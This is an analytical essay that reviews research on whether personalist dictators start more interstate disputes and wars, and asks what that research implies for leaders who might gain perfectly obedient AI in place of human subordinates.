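# Personalist dictatorships and war: what they suggest about leaders with obedient AI

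## Unchecked leaders, obedient AI and the inference from one to the other

A personalist dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, is an autocracy in which one person controls appointments, the ruling party and the security forces, so that no organised group can check or remove the ruler. Political scientists have found that such rulers start military disputes more often than most other rulers, and a common explanation is that nobody at home can punish them for it. This finding is relevant to AI because much of what restrains a ruler is his need for other people, from generals to clerks. If AI could do their work and always obeyed, a general secretary or a prime minister might become as unchecked as Saddam was. Whether the finding would apply to such a leader depends on what the political scientists measured and on which check the AI would remove.

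### Four kinds of dictatorship

Many dictators answer to others in their regime. In a party regime, senior party figures can replace the leader. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out in October 1964. In a junta, officers have that power. Argentina's military rulers, who had seized power in 1976, forced out their president, Roberto Viola, before he had finished his first year. Nobody in Iraq had that power over Saddam Hussein, who purged the leadership of his own party within days of becoming president in 1979.

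In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks uses these differences to classify autocracies and test which kinds start conflicts. She sorts regimes by whether the leader faces an effective domestic audience, meaning people inside the country who can punish or remove him, and by whether the regime is civilian or military.

| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
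| **An elite can remove the leader** | Machine (Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Junta (Argentina, 1976–1983) |
| **No group can remove the leader** | Boss (Iraq under Saddam Hussein) | Strongman (Uganda under Idi Amin) |

Bosses and strongmen are both personalist dictators. Weeks separates them, and separates machines from juntas, because she expects officers to be more willing than civilians to use force, so an audience of officers may restrain a leader only weakly or not at all. The labels describe a regime at a given time, and a regime can move from one to another. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Jessica Weeks* lists Mao Zedong beside Saddam as the stereotypical unchecked dictator, but China under Mao's successors in the 1980s was much closer to a machine. The worry about AI is that it could push regimes towards the bottom row.

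### Starting a dispute and starting a war

Most of this research counts disputes, and most disputes never become wars. The data come from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic catalogue of conflicts between states. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014 and includes every case in which one state explicitly threatened, displayed or used force against another state's government, representatives, forces, property or territory. Coders grade each act by severity. Putting troops on alert or fortifying a border counts as a display of force, a blockade or a clash between patrols counts as a use of force, and war is the top grade. Every war in the project's data on pairs of states belongs to a dispute, according to its *COW War Data, 1816–2007*.

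Researchers then build a table with one row per year for each ordered pair of states, a unit they call the directed dyad-year. Iraq towards Iran in 1980 is one row, and Iran towards Iraq in 1980 is another. For each row they ask whether the first state started a dispute with the second. Starting a dispute generally means taking the first militarized step, whoever caused the quarrel, so a state that mobilises its army in response to a trade embargo is the initiator. Threats and border incidents count as disputes, so a ruler can have a long record made up mostly of these without having fought more wars than his neighbours.

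### Why a settlement usually exists

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave this idea its standard form. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can instead start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, these divisions run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the bargaining range.

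Let state A win a war with probability *p*, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. If both sides are neutral toward risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs.

Fearon asks why states ever fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. His main answers are that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it, and that neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain. Both answers treat a state as one actor with one set of interests. He also says that war can happen because leaders enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thinks mechanisms of this sort are very important in practice but sets them aside, though they are the ones that matter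 for dictators.

### When the leader's stakes differ from the country's

Fearon's $100 example can include such a leader if the ruler of state A feels none of the $20 that war costs his country. War is then worth $50 to him and still $30 to the other side, so he will accept anything above $50 and his opponent will concede anything below $70. The range of possible settlements is half as wide, but it still exists, so he can drive a harder bargain without needing to fight. If war also brings him something no settlement could, such as emergency powers or a place in the history books, and he values it at $25, then war is worth $75 to him. His opponent will concede no more than $70, so they cannot agree on a division. The range vanishes once his private gain from fighting exceeds the other side's $20 cost.

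The bargaining range can also widen. If colleagues would throw the ruler out after a bloody war, and that prospect brings his personal cost to $35, war is worth only $15 to him and he will settle for much less. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders*, a teaching page, also counts a leader's personal gains and losses as part of the cost of war, and notes that the range can grow as well as disappear.

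In this model, impunity alone does not cause war between two well-informed states that can trust each other's promises. It removes one reason for restraint, and what happens next depends on what the leader wants. Impunity may still lead to more threats, because a leader who holds out for a better deal has more occasion to make them.

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli worked out how large the gap between a leader's interests and his country's has to be before it can lead to war. They define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war, divided by the share of the country's wealth that he has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the whole country would.

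In a simple example, two countries have 100 units of wealth each and even odds of winning a war. War destroys 10 units on each side, and the winner takes 50 from the loser, so each country loses 10 on average by fighting. A leader with bias *B* weighs an expected gain of 25 × *B* against an expected loss of 35, so he wants war once *B* passes 1.4. An opponent with no bias would pay up to 10 units to avoid the war, which is enough until *B* reaches about 2.3. Above that, the opponent won't pay enough to keep the peace, even if both sides can bind themselves to a treaty. Between the two thresholds, the opponent pays the biased leader not to fight, which is why Jackson and Morelli find that a country can benefit from having such a leader.

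They also allow for bias below 1, for example in a democratic leader who expects to lose office if he loses a war. They start from the hypothesis that democracies have less biased leaders and do not measure whether this is true.

### Two kinds of AI

AI obedient to the leader faithfully carries out one person's instructions, never refuses, and has no aims of its own. AI bound by law or office obeys whoever lawfully holds an office, within limits that the office-holder cannot change alone. The two may behave identically for years until the leader loses a vote, when the obedient AI still takes orders from that leader and the office-bound AI takes them from the successor. Both are idealisations, since real systems misread instructions and break down.

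Most writing about AI and war does not consider AI that might serve a ruler against the interests of his own state. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals, and explicitly leaves out individual leaders and interest groups within states. The Metasophist's blog post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* concludes that AI that stays under a country's control would not make war much likelier, but it treats the two players, a hegemon and a challenger, as whole countries.

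### The inference, step by step

The argument from dictators to AI runs as follows.

1. Leaders whom nobody can check start more conflicts than leaders who face a check.
2. The missing check is the cause of the difference.
3. The check consists of people who can withhold their obedience or remove the leader.
4. AI obedient to the leader would replace those people.
5. Therefore any leader who has such AI, in any kind of regime, would behave in foreign policy like a personalist dictator.

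The first premise is an empirical claim about past rulers. The second is harder to establish, and Weeks offers a competing explanation. She argues that personalist regimes lack a mechanism for restraining or removing a belligerent leader, but also that they tend to select leaders who are personally readier to use force. If selection is the main cause of their belligerence, a cautious chancellor who gained obedient AI would remain cautious. Premise 4 is a forecast about technology and institutions, and the dictatorship studies contain no evidence for or against it.

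*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to making the whole argument. It starts from Fearon's remark about leaders who escape the costs of war. It argues that as AI grows more powerful, dictators might hope to hold absolute power "without support from other humans", which could weaken one of the checks on their starting a nuclear war, since such a war would be very unpopular. The essay extends the worry to democratic leaders, who may come to believe that elections will not decide their future. It is tentative, though, and suggests that AI probably won't do much to widen the gap between leaders' interests and their countries'. It does not use the research on dictatorships.

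Other writers make individual parts of the argument. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, makes a version of premise 4 about repression at home, arguing that a ruler who can automate surveillance and policing no longer has to pay human enforcers or rely on them.

A larger body of work reaches a similar conclusion about war by considering casualties. Sauer and Schornig (2012), in *Killer Drones*, argue that reliance on unmanned weapons may make democracies more war-prone, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent by lowering their political cost. Political Violence at Glance's *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk* (2016) draws on Kant's idea that citizens who both vote and serve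 as soldiers will not support unnecessary wars, and observes that armies are now less closely tied to voters. In all of these, the public keeps its power over the leader but has less motive to use it. In the argument from obedience, the public may object as strongly as ever but have no power to act on its objections. That argument combines research on how dictators behave abroad with research on what AI would do to a ruler's dependence on people, and combining them needs its own defence.

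### Refusal and removal

Premise 3 combines two checks that work in different ways. Subordinates can refuse to carry out a leader's decision, as when a general declines to pass on an order, conscripts desert, or an official delays the paperwork until it is too late to act. An audience, such as a party leadership or an electorate, can remove the leader from office. The threat of removal works mostly before a war, because a leader who expects to lose office over a bad war has a reason not to begin one. It raises the leader's personal cost of war, in the terms of the $100 example, while refusal makes the war harder to fight.

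The dictatorship studies are mainly about whether leaders can be removed. Weeks sorts regimes by whether insiders can hold the leader accountable, not by whether troops obey. The historical record also provides little evidence about a world in which no one can refuse orders, because Saddam's army, like Khrushchev's, consisted of people who could desert. Every personalist dictator in the data still needed soldiers, even without a domestic audience that could punish him.

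Obedient AI would most directly weaken subordinates' ability to check a leader by refusing orders, which is the check these studies cover least. It would affect the removal of leaders indirectly. Khrushchev's colleagues could vote him out in 1964 partly because the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was on their side. Had the KGB been a machine that answered to Khrushchev personally, he could have ignored the vote or arrested the voters. Removal succeeds when enough people stop obeying the leader, so it too depends on a kind of refusal. That would change if the AI obeyed whoever held the office, because the vote itself would transfer its obedience to the successor. A leader with this kind of AI might never face a reluctant general but could still be voted out.

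## Which autocracies start more conflicts

The evidence that unchecked leaders start more conflicts is strongest for civilian personalists, whom Weeks calls bosses. In the main statistical tests since 2012, they started more disputes than democracies and usually more than party regimes. The evidence on military personalists is mixed. Studies disagree about how much of the effect remains when researchers compare each pair of states only with itself over time. That comparison comes closest to testing what would happen if a particular leader became unchecked.

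### The early rankings

The political scientist Barbara Geddes made systematic comparison possible by sorting post-1945 autocracies into personalist, military and single-party regimes. In *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002) used her data to test whether dictatorships of the same type keep the peace with each other, as democracies largely do. They found no war since 1945 between two personalist dictators or between two military regimes. Single-party regimes had fought each other, as China and Vietnam, both under communist parties, did in 1979.

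Pairs of personalist regimes, however, were no less likely to get into militarized disputes than pairs of different regime types, while pairs of single-party regimes seemed more peaceful. War between two states is so rare that a small group of regimes could easily go fifty years without one, so the result for disputes is probably more informative. But the study counted every state that took part in a dispute, whoever started it.

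In *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) studied pairs of one single-party regime and one personalist dictatorship, and found that the single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes against the personalists. Peceny and Butler (2004) extended the analysis to every combination of autocracies in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*. They summarized the earlier work on Geddes's data as showing that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict.

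Brian Lai and Dan Slater challenged this ranking in *Institutions of the offensive* (2006), which covers disputes from 1950 to 1992. They argued that earlier research had paid too much attention to whether one person or a group makes a regime's decisions, and too little to which organisation keeps the regime in power. A ruling party gives a dictator ways of controlling society and holding the elite together. Rulers who depend on the army have fewer such means, so they are less secure and have more reason to rally support at home by starting a quarrel abroad. Lai and Slater found that military regimes started more disputes than single-party regimes, whether or not one man dominated the regime.

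If they are right, a party leader whom his colleagues could not remove would be no more dangerous to neighbouring countries than one whom the politburo could vote out. Obedient AI in a party regime would then be less worrying, because it could free the leader from his colleagues without making disputes more frequent.

### Weeks's test

Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* tests both possibilities together, using data for 1946 to 1999, about 900,000 directed dyad-years. It scores autocracies on personalism and military rule, based on yes/no answers that Geddes had collected for her own classification. The personalism score is higher where the leader holds power in his own hands, for example where high office depends on his personal favour or he controls the security services himself. The military score uses questions such as whether the leader has been a senior officer and whether officers hold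 cabinet posts unrelated to defence. Together the two scores sort regimes into Weeks's four types. A strongman regime, for example, scores high on both.

Using two scales matters because a general who rules alone is both a military and a personalist ruler, and a scheme that treats these as alternatives can record only one. Lai and Slater had also used four types, but they took them from general databases on political institutions, so some of their disagreement with Weeks may come from classifying regimes differently.

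Weeks estimates a logistic regression, which models how the odds of an event vary with the characteristics of each case, and uses democracies as the baseline. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient for strongmen is 0.832, so their odds of starting a dispute are *e*<sup>0.832</sup> ≈ 2.3 times a democracy's when the other characteristics in the model are equal. Her full pooled model combines the data for all pairs of states and years and controls for characteristics of the two states and their relationship.

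| Regime that might start the dispute | Coefficient | Odds ratio against a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongman | 0.832 | 2.30 |
| Boss | 0.649 | 1.91 |
| Junta | 0.515 | 1.67 |
| Machine | −0.459 | 0.63 |

Disputes with a given state in a given year are so rare that their odds and probabilities are nearly equal. A boss is therefore nearly twice as likely as a comparable democracy to start one, and a machine is about a third less likely. Weeks is more cautious about machines, concluding only that civilian regimes with a powerful elite audience are no more belligerent overall than democracies.

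In the table's pooled model, the odds of starting a conflict are about three times as high for a boss, an unchecked civilian leader, as for a machine, whose civilian leader faces a domestic audience (*e*<sup>0.649 + 0.459</sup> ≈ 3.0). This is the comparison that would matter if AI freed a party leader from his party. The odds for a boss are only about 14 per cent higher than those for a junta, whose officers answer to other officers.

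Weeks illustrates the size of the effects with Iraq and Kuwait, changing only Iraq's regime type and keeping the pair's other characteristics fixed. Any change in the predicted risk that Iraq starts a dispute with Kuwait therefore comes from the regime. In a logistic model, switching from a machine to a boss triples the odds for every pair of states, but the increase in risk depends on how high the risk already was. If the yearly risk between two hostile neighbours were 2 per cent under a machine, it would be nearly 6 per cent under a boss. If the risk between two distant states were 1 in 10,000, a boss would raise it to only 3 in 10,000.

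This kind of prediction applies an average difference between regimes to one well-known case. It does not separately test what happened in Iraq, and it cannot show what a different Iraqi leader, whose colleagues could dismiss him, would have done in 1990.

### The same states over time

The pooled model compares Iraq with Sweden as well as with itself at other times. If personalist regimes arise in places where states have more disputes, perhaps because their borders are new or oil lies near them, the pooled estimate of the regime's effect will include some of the effect of the place. A fixed-effects estimate avoids this by using only changes over time within the same pair of states. For example, it compares how often Argentina started disputes with Chile under its generals with how often it did so under the elected governments before and after them.

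With fixed effects, Weeks's odds ratios relative to democracies are 1.57 for juntas, 1.38 for bosses and 1.33 for strongmen (coefficients of 0.449, 0.321 and 0.287). These estimates do not show that personalist regimes start more disputes than juntas. The order is the reverse of that in the pooled model, though the three figures are close together. Strongmen's odds of starting a dispute are 33 per cent higher than democracies', down from 130 per cent higher in the pooled model.

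This may be weaker evidence than it seems. Fixed-effects models drop every pair of states in which the first never started a dispute, because the outcome for that pair never changes. A state whose regime type never changes also contributes nothing to the estimate for that type. The estimates therefore rest on the limited number of states that both changed regime and started disputes, which makes them less precise. The models may also miss a leader who gathers power gradually, since he can stay in the same category throughout.

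To capture gradual change, Joseph Wright, who compiled newer data on autocracies with Geddes and Erica Frantz, built a personalism index that can vary from year to year. In a pooled model his result matches Weeks's, with more personalism associated with a 13 to 23 per cent higher risk of starting a dispute. With fixed effects the estimated increase falls to 8 or 9 per cent and is no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Weeks's odds ratios, which describe a switch from one regime type to another rather than movement along a scale. But both sets of results weaken when the comparison is within pairs.

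Wright's estimate remains positive, so the effect may still exist despite losing significance. But his smaller figure is more relevant to AI, because a prime minister or general secretary who acquired obedient AI would still have the same neighbours and the same history of quarrels. Lasting differences between regions such as the Middle East and Scandinavia therefore don't help predict what that leader would do.

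Even a firm estimate within pairs would not settle Weeks's point about selection, because a regime often becomes personalist when a more ruthless leader takes over.

### Territory explains the juntas but not the bosses

Juntas might look aggressive because they arise in states with contested borders. Such a state needs a large army, and a large army with money and prestige is well placed to seize power. The border also gives the state more occasions to threaten its neighbours. Kim (2016) tests this idea in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*

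Kim first examines where juntas emerge, using two measures of rivalry between states. One counts two states as rivals if they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. The other relies on historians' evidence that leaders saw each other's countries as threatening competitors. A junta is about three times as likely to emerge in a country with a territorial rivalry as in a country with no rivalry by the first measure, and about twice as likely by the second. Rivalries over other matters are not significantly associated with juntas, and territorial rivalries have no systematic association with bosses, strongmen or machines.

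The second step repeats the test of who starts disputes, using 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000. The figures below are Kim's estimates, converted to odds ratios relative to democracies. The right-hand column comes from a random-effects model, which gives each ordered pair of states its own baseline risk. Unlike a fixed-effects model, it also uses differences between pairs.

| Regime | Pooled, no rivalries | Pooled, with territorial rivalries | Random effects, with territorial rivalries |
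|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.54 | 2.74 | 3.35 |
| Strongman | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.64 |
| Junta | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Machine | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| Monarchy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

In the pooled model without rivalries, juntas start more disputes than machines, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once Kim adds territorial rivalries. Strongmen still start more disputes than machines in the pooled model with rivalries, but the difference is barely significant and disappears when each pair of states has its own baseline. Bosses start the most disputes in every model. In the model with pair baselines and territorial rivalries, their odds of starting one are more than three times those of democracies and about twice those of machines. Kim's formal tests compare military types with civilian ones, so they do not directly test whether bosses start more disputes than machines.

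Kim also separates territorial disputes from all others. Juntas and strongmen start more disputes than machines only when the dispute is over territory. If military rulers were simply inclined to use force, they should start more non-territorial disputes too. Bosses, by contrast, stand out in non-territorial disputes, so inherited border quarrels don't seem to explain their belligerence.

These results support Weeks on bosses (civilian personalists) but contradict her on strongmen (military personalists), whom she expected to be at least as belligerent. When Kim controls for rivalries of every kind and gives each pair of countries its own baseline, strongmen's odds of starting a conflict are only about 1.2 times those of democracies, and the difference is not statistically significant. If impunity at home were the whole explanation, strongmen should start conflicts about as often as bosses,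 so something else about bosses may also make them more belligerent.

Kim's controls for rivalry may also remove part of the effect of regime type. Under the measure that counts disputes, a ruler who keeps picking fights with a neighbour over the same issue creates a rivalry, and the model then attributes some of his fights to that rivalry. Kim treats rivalries as given but acknowledges that military rulers may start them deliberately to strengthen their own position. If they do, the estimates for strongmen and juntas are too low.

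Kim also tests other definitions of a dispute and its initiator. The state that makes the first militarized move may be reacting to a threat, so Kim also codes as initiator the state that wanted to change the status quo. Bosses again rank first, with about four times a democracy's odds of initiating a dispute in the random-effects model without rivalries. The standard data also include minor incidents that no leader authorised, but the main findings hold when Kim counts only disputes in which a state used force, or uses a separate catalogue of international crises instead. The bosses' record therefore does not consist only of threats and unauthorised incidents.

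Kim's fixed-effects estimates are similar to the random-effects ones, which is more favourable to the theory than Weeks's or Wright's results. The three analyses use different regime data and define each regime type differently, and nobody seems to have settled which of these differences explains the gap in results.

### How much evidence 900,000 rows contain

The political scientist Hein Goemans criticised Weeks's research design in a roundtable on her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (Reiter, Downes et al., 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*). Her theory concerns how a country's politics affect its own behaviour, whoever its opponent is, and regime type seldom changes. Goemans therefore objects that using directed dyad-years (one observation per year for each ordered pair of countries) multiplies the number of observations and makes the standard errors too small, which understates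 the uncertainty of her estimates.

According to *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a chapter of an online teaching text, a study of global conflict trends has at most about 200 yearly data points, while a directed-dyad-year dataset for the same period has 1,836,630 observations.

 

The extra rows are far from independent. Iraq's regime type in 1980 appears once for every other state in the world, so well over a hundred rows repeat the same fact. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Alex Weisiger counts 548 country-years of boss rule and 584 of strongman rule in Weeks's book data. These numbers are a better guide than 900,000 to how much we can learn about personalists from the data, though many of those years belong to the same few rulers.

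Weeks replied that her tests match her theory, because both the regime type and the decision to start a dispute concern the first state in the pair. She kept the pairs because many of the strongest predictors of conflict, such as distance, shared interests and trade, describe relationships between two states. A table with one row per country would have to average these predictors, and the regime estimates might then include their effects. She also cited her fixed-effects models and said she hoped others would test how much the conclusions depend on the design.

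Kim's study contains such a test, which counts how many disputes each state started in a year across 5,986 country-years. Bosses start roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many as democracies, a statistically significant difference in all six versions of the model. None of the other three types differs significantly from democracies in any version. The finding about bosses therefore holds up against Goemans's objection, but the finding about strongmen does not. The effect for bosses is about half the size it has in the analysis of pairs.

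Goemans also objected that a regime's type can stay the same for decades, so it cannot explain why a ruler went to war in 1938 and not in 1933. In his view, a convincing test would ask what a democracy or a junta would have done in the same circumstances, and Weeks's case studies do not do this systematically. Weeks agreed that a fuller theory should include factors that change over time. The objection matters less for the argument about AI, which is about how often unchecked leaders start conflicts, not when they start them.

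### Which regimes belong in which category

Regimes that Weeks classifies as machines start fewer disputes than democracies, while those Kim classifies as machines start more. Part of the reason may be that the two sort regimes differently. Kim's machines include some regimes that Geddes, Wright and Frantz label hybrids of party and personal rule. Kim's juntas include the regimes they label hybrids of party, personal and military rule, such as Egypt from 1953 to 2008, whereas Weeks codes Egypt in 1967, under Gamal Abdel Nasser, as a strongman regime.

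Experts on Egypt would not necessarily settle how to code Nasser's regime. In the roundtable, Alexander Downes cites research by Risa Brooks that describes Nasser as in a struggle with his own military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who sent forces into the Sinai in 1967 without consulting him. On that evidence, Nasser was not an unchecked ruler. Weeks conceded that the case is hard to code.

If Kim's machines and juntas include some leaders whom their parties or fellow officers could no longer check, Kim's categories would mix checked and unchecked rulers, and the estimates could understate the difference between bosses and machines. Kim also tried another coding, which combined Weeks's measure of personalism with a classification based only on whether the leader had been an officer. Military-led regimes still did not start more disputes than civilian-led ones.

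Weisiger was more concerned about the regimes that Weeks's four types leave out. The four types cover 2,053 country-years. Another 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes, and 1,446 to stable autocracies outside the types, most of them monarchies. Weisiger argues that some of these stable autocracies could count as machines, because clerics can hold Iran's leaders to account and a royal family can depose a king, as happened in Qatar in 1995. These states were left out because Geddes omitted them from her data, and reclassifying them as machines might change the estimate for that type.

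Kim treats monarchies as a separate type of regime and finds that they start fewer disputes than any other type. Kim suggests that royal families may share power through consultative councils, which would make monarchies another example of rulers whom insiders restrain. This explanation is a guess, though, and Kim says the link between monarchy and conflict needs more research.

Weisiger also wondered whether communist ideology, rather than the elite audience, makes machines peaceful. Over 60 per cent of the machine country-years in Weeks's data (387 of 627) belong to communist states. A leadership that believed history was on its side might see no point in risky wars, whether or not colleagues could remove the leader. In a preliminary check, however, Weisiger found that the peaceful record came mainly from non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI. He added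 that the overlap between machines and communist states makes the two influences hard to separate. Weeks agreed that researchers should test further confounding variables and check that no particular group of regimes in the leftover category drives her results.

### Wars and recent cases

Goemans points out that one state can start a dispute but a war requires at least two, so a higher rate of disputes need not bring a proportionate increase in wars. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, an article in a Russian journal, records which type of regime initiated each of 38 armed conflicts between states from 1946 to 2007. Autocracies started more than democracies, and among autocracies personalist dictatorships generally ranked ahead of military regimes. This fits the pattern for bosses, but a count of 38 cases cannot separate the effect of the regime from the effects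 of borders, rivals and military strength.

None of these counts includes Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, which many people now have in mind when they worry about unchecked rulers. Weeks's data end in 1999, Kim's in 2000 and the list of 38 conflicts in 2007. These end dates also matter for conclusions about China. Weeks generally codes China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter, who introduced the roundtable, inferred that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That inference holds only while senior party figures can restrain or remove their leader.

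## Leaders who can lose a war and stay in power

A party leadership restrains its leader partly because he knows it may remove him after a defeat. A general secretary considering an invasion knows that if it fails, his colleagues will want someone to blame and will have the votes to replace him. He can ignore this if he is almost sure to win, but if the odds are close to even, it may persuade him to accept a poor settlement instead. A ruler whom nobody at home can replace also loses soldiers, money and perhaps territory in a defeat, but he keeps his position, so he can accept odds that the general secretary would refuse.

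If this is why personalists start more disputes, they should also usually stay in power after losing a war. They should lose a larger share of their wars too, because they enter more wars whose outcome is doubtful. Weeks finds both patterns, although the second has other possible explanations.

### After a defeat

By Weeks's count, 12.5 per cent of the personalist leaders who lost a war were out of office within two years. Some would have lost office in that time even without a war, so the risk from defeat itself may have been lower. But leaders have some choice over their wars. Dictators with good reason to fear a coup may have avoided any war they could lose, in which case those who fought and lost were safer to begin with than the average personalist leader.

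In Argentina's junta, by contrast, General Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers forced him out within days of his defeat. He had sent troops to seize the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain retook them in June.

Weeks examined the fate of defeated leaders more fully in *Dictators at War and Peace*. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Downes reports that unconstrained leaders were far more likely than constrained ones to survive a defeat. Leaders of juntas lost office after a defeat at about the same rate as leaders of machines and democracies. Yet juntas start more disputes than machines in Weeks's main model, so the risk of removal cannot be the only influence on a leader's caution. His audience's preferences also matter, and a junta's officers may want a war.

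Domestic audiences have most reason to punish the leader who chose the war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. She found that audiences are willing to punish culpable leaders who lose, and that such leaders are more likely than others to achieve a favourable outcome. The second finding fits the idea that a leader who expects to be blamed tries harder to avoid defeat.

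*War outcomes and leader tenure* (Croco and Weeks 2016) considers both leaders' culpability for a war and their vulnerability to removal. The war's outcome affected how long culpable leaders stayed in office in democracies and in autocracies whose institutions made leaders vulnerable. It did not affect the tenure of less vulnerable autocrats, culpable or not. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because it concerns the leaders who chose the war and could expect the blame.

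However, a leader may have to act to stay in power after a defeat. Nasser remained president after Israel crushed Egypt in 1967, but in Brooks's account he survived only by confronting his rivals in the army and purging them. His chance of removal depended on whether enough people would carry out the purge. A leader with obedient AI would depend less on people's willingness to do so.

### Which regimes lose their wars

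According to Michael McKoy's review of Weeks's book, machines lost 25 per cent of their wars between 1921 and 2007, democracies 28 per cent, bosses 56 per cent and strongmen 73 per cent. Weeks still found bosses and strongmen significantly more likely to lose after controlling for other influences on who wins, such as military capabilities and alliances.

These percentages rest on few wars. Juntas fought only eight and lost three, and four of the eight were Japan's. Weeks counts the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat and the other three as draws, including the war with China that began in 1937 and the 1939 border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan. Weisiger points out that other reasonable choices would change the result. If the war with China and Nomonhan count as defeats, juntas lost five of eight. If all of Japan's fighting counts as a single lost war, as Weeks treats Germany's in the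 same period, they lost three of five. Either count would make juntas look much more like personalists.

The figures also include wars in which the other side attacked, where the ruler did not choose the odds. A high rate of defeat also does not show why a ruler entered a risky war. He may have known the odds and accepted them because defeat would not cost him his office, or he may have misjudged them. His army may also have been weak because he had spent years protecting himself from it.

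Weeks's theory allows for several of these reasons. In it, leaders and their audiences weigh the benefits of winning, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the likelihood of victory. Removal after a lost war is one of the costs of defeat. Goemans objects that all four considerations vary together across her regime types, so her case studies cannot show which of them makes machines more peaceful than juntas. The same problem applies to the second premise of the argument about AI, that the missing check causes the difference.

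McKoy's objection comes from Soviet history. The Soviet Union invaded Finland under Stalin, whom Weeks classifies as a boss, but it invaded Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 under collective leaderships. Hungary and Czechoslovakia don't count strongly against the mechanism, because both were far weaker than the Soviet Union and fear of removal should deter a leader only from wars he might lose. Afghanistan is harder to explain, because the invasion led to the longest foreign war the Soviet Union ever fought. The leadership may have expected an easy success. If so, accountable leaders can also badly misjudge a war, and their colleagues' power to punish failure helps only if someone foresees the failure.

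North Vietnam is a better example of colleagues restraining a leader. Le Duan, the party's general secretary, wanted a more aggressive approach to South Vietnam before others in the government did. McKoy infers that he might have started a direct confrontation sooner if his colleagues had constrained him less.

### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

Saddam Hussein remained in power after Iraq's eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988, though the war had left the country deep in debt and gained it nothing. On 2 August 1990 he invaded Kuwait. The United Nations Security Council gave him until 15 January 1991 to withdraw, and he refused. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then drove its army out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. Saddam's forces crushed the revolts that followed in the Shia south and the Kurdish north, and he ruled for another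 twelve years.

Weeks uses the invasion of Kuwait as one of her main examples of a boss's decision. In Weisiger's summary, she presents it as a risky gamble that a less megalomaniacal leader, with more reason to fear punishment, would have avoided. The aftermath supports her in one respect, since Saddam was still president two years after he lost the war and the country rose against him.

McKoy thinks that fear is an equally plausible motive. Saddam needed oil revenue to pay off the important groups at home who kept him in power, and Kuwait reduced that revenue by overproducing and, allegedly, by drilling at an angle into Iraqi oil. Sending the army to Kuwait also kept a large, mostly Shia and increasingly discontented force away from home. Weeks acknowledges that there was talk of a coup among Sunni generals as the crisis grew. McKoy suggests that the revolts may even have saved Saddam by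 rallying to him the army and the Sunni population, who might otherwise have overthrown him.

If McKoy is right, Saddam survived partly by luck, and he may not have counted on surviving when he decided to invade. The 12.5 per cent figure describes what happened to defeated personalists, but their decisions depended on what they expected. A dictator who believed he had an even chance of falling after a defeat would have been no more reckless than a general secretary who believed the same.

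Impunity also explains Saddam's invasion of Kuwait better than it explains his refusal to withdraw. In August 1990 he had an easy target and could hope that nobody would intervene. By January 1991 he faced a far stronger coalition and could have left without a fight. A leader with nothing to fear from defeat would still prefer a peaceful withdrawal to losing much of his army. Saddam either misjudged the war or thought that withdrawing was dangerous too.

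### How good the odds have to be

A simple formula shows how much the risk of removal could matter. Suppose a leader can accept a settlement or fight for the whole of whatever is in dispute. Set the value of the whole prize at 1 and the value of the settlement at *s*. Let *p* be his chance of winning, *c* the cost of fighting as he feels it, *r* the chance that he loses office if he is defeated, and *K* the cost to him of losing it. A defeat happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*)*rK*. War pays the leader if

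*p* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*rK* > *s*.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of winning at which he prefers war:

*p* > (*s* + *c* + *rK*) / (1 + *rK*).

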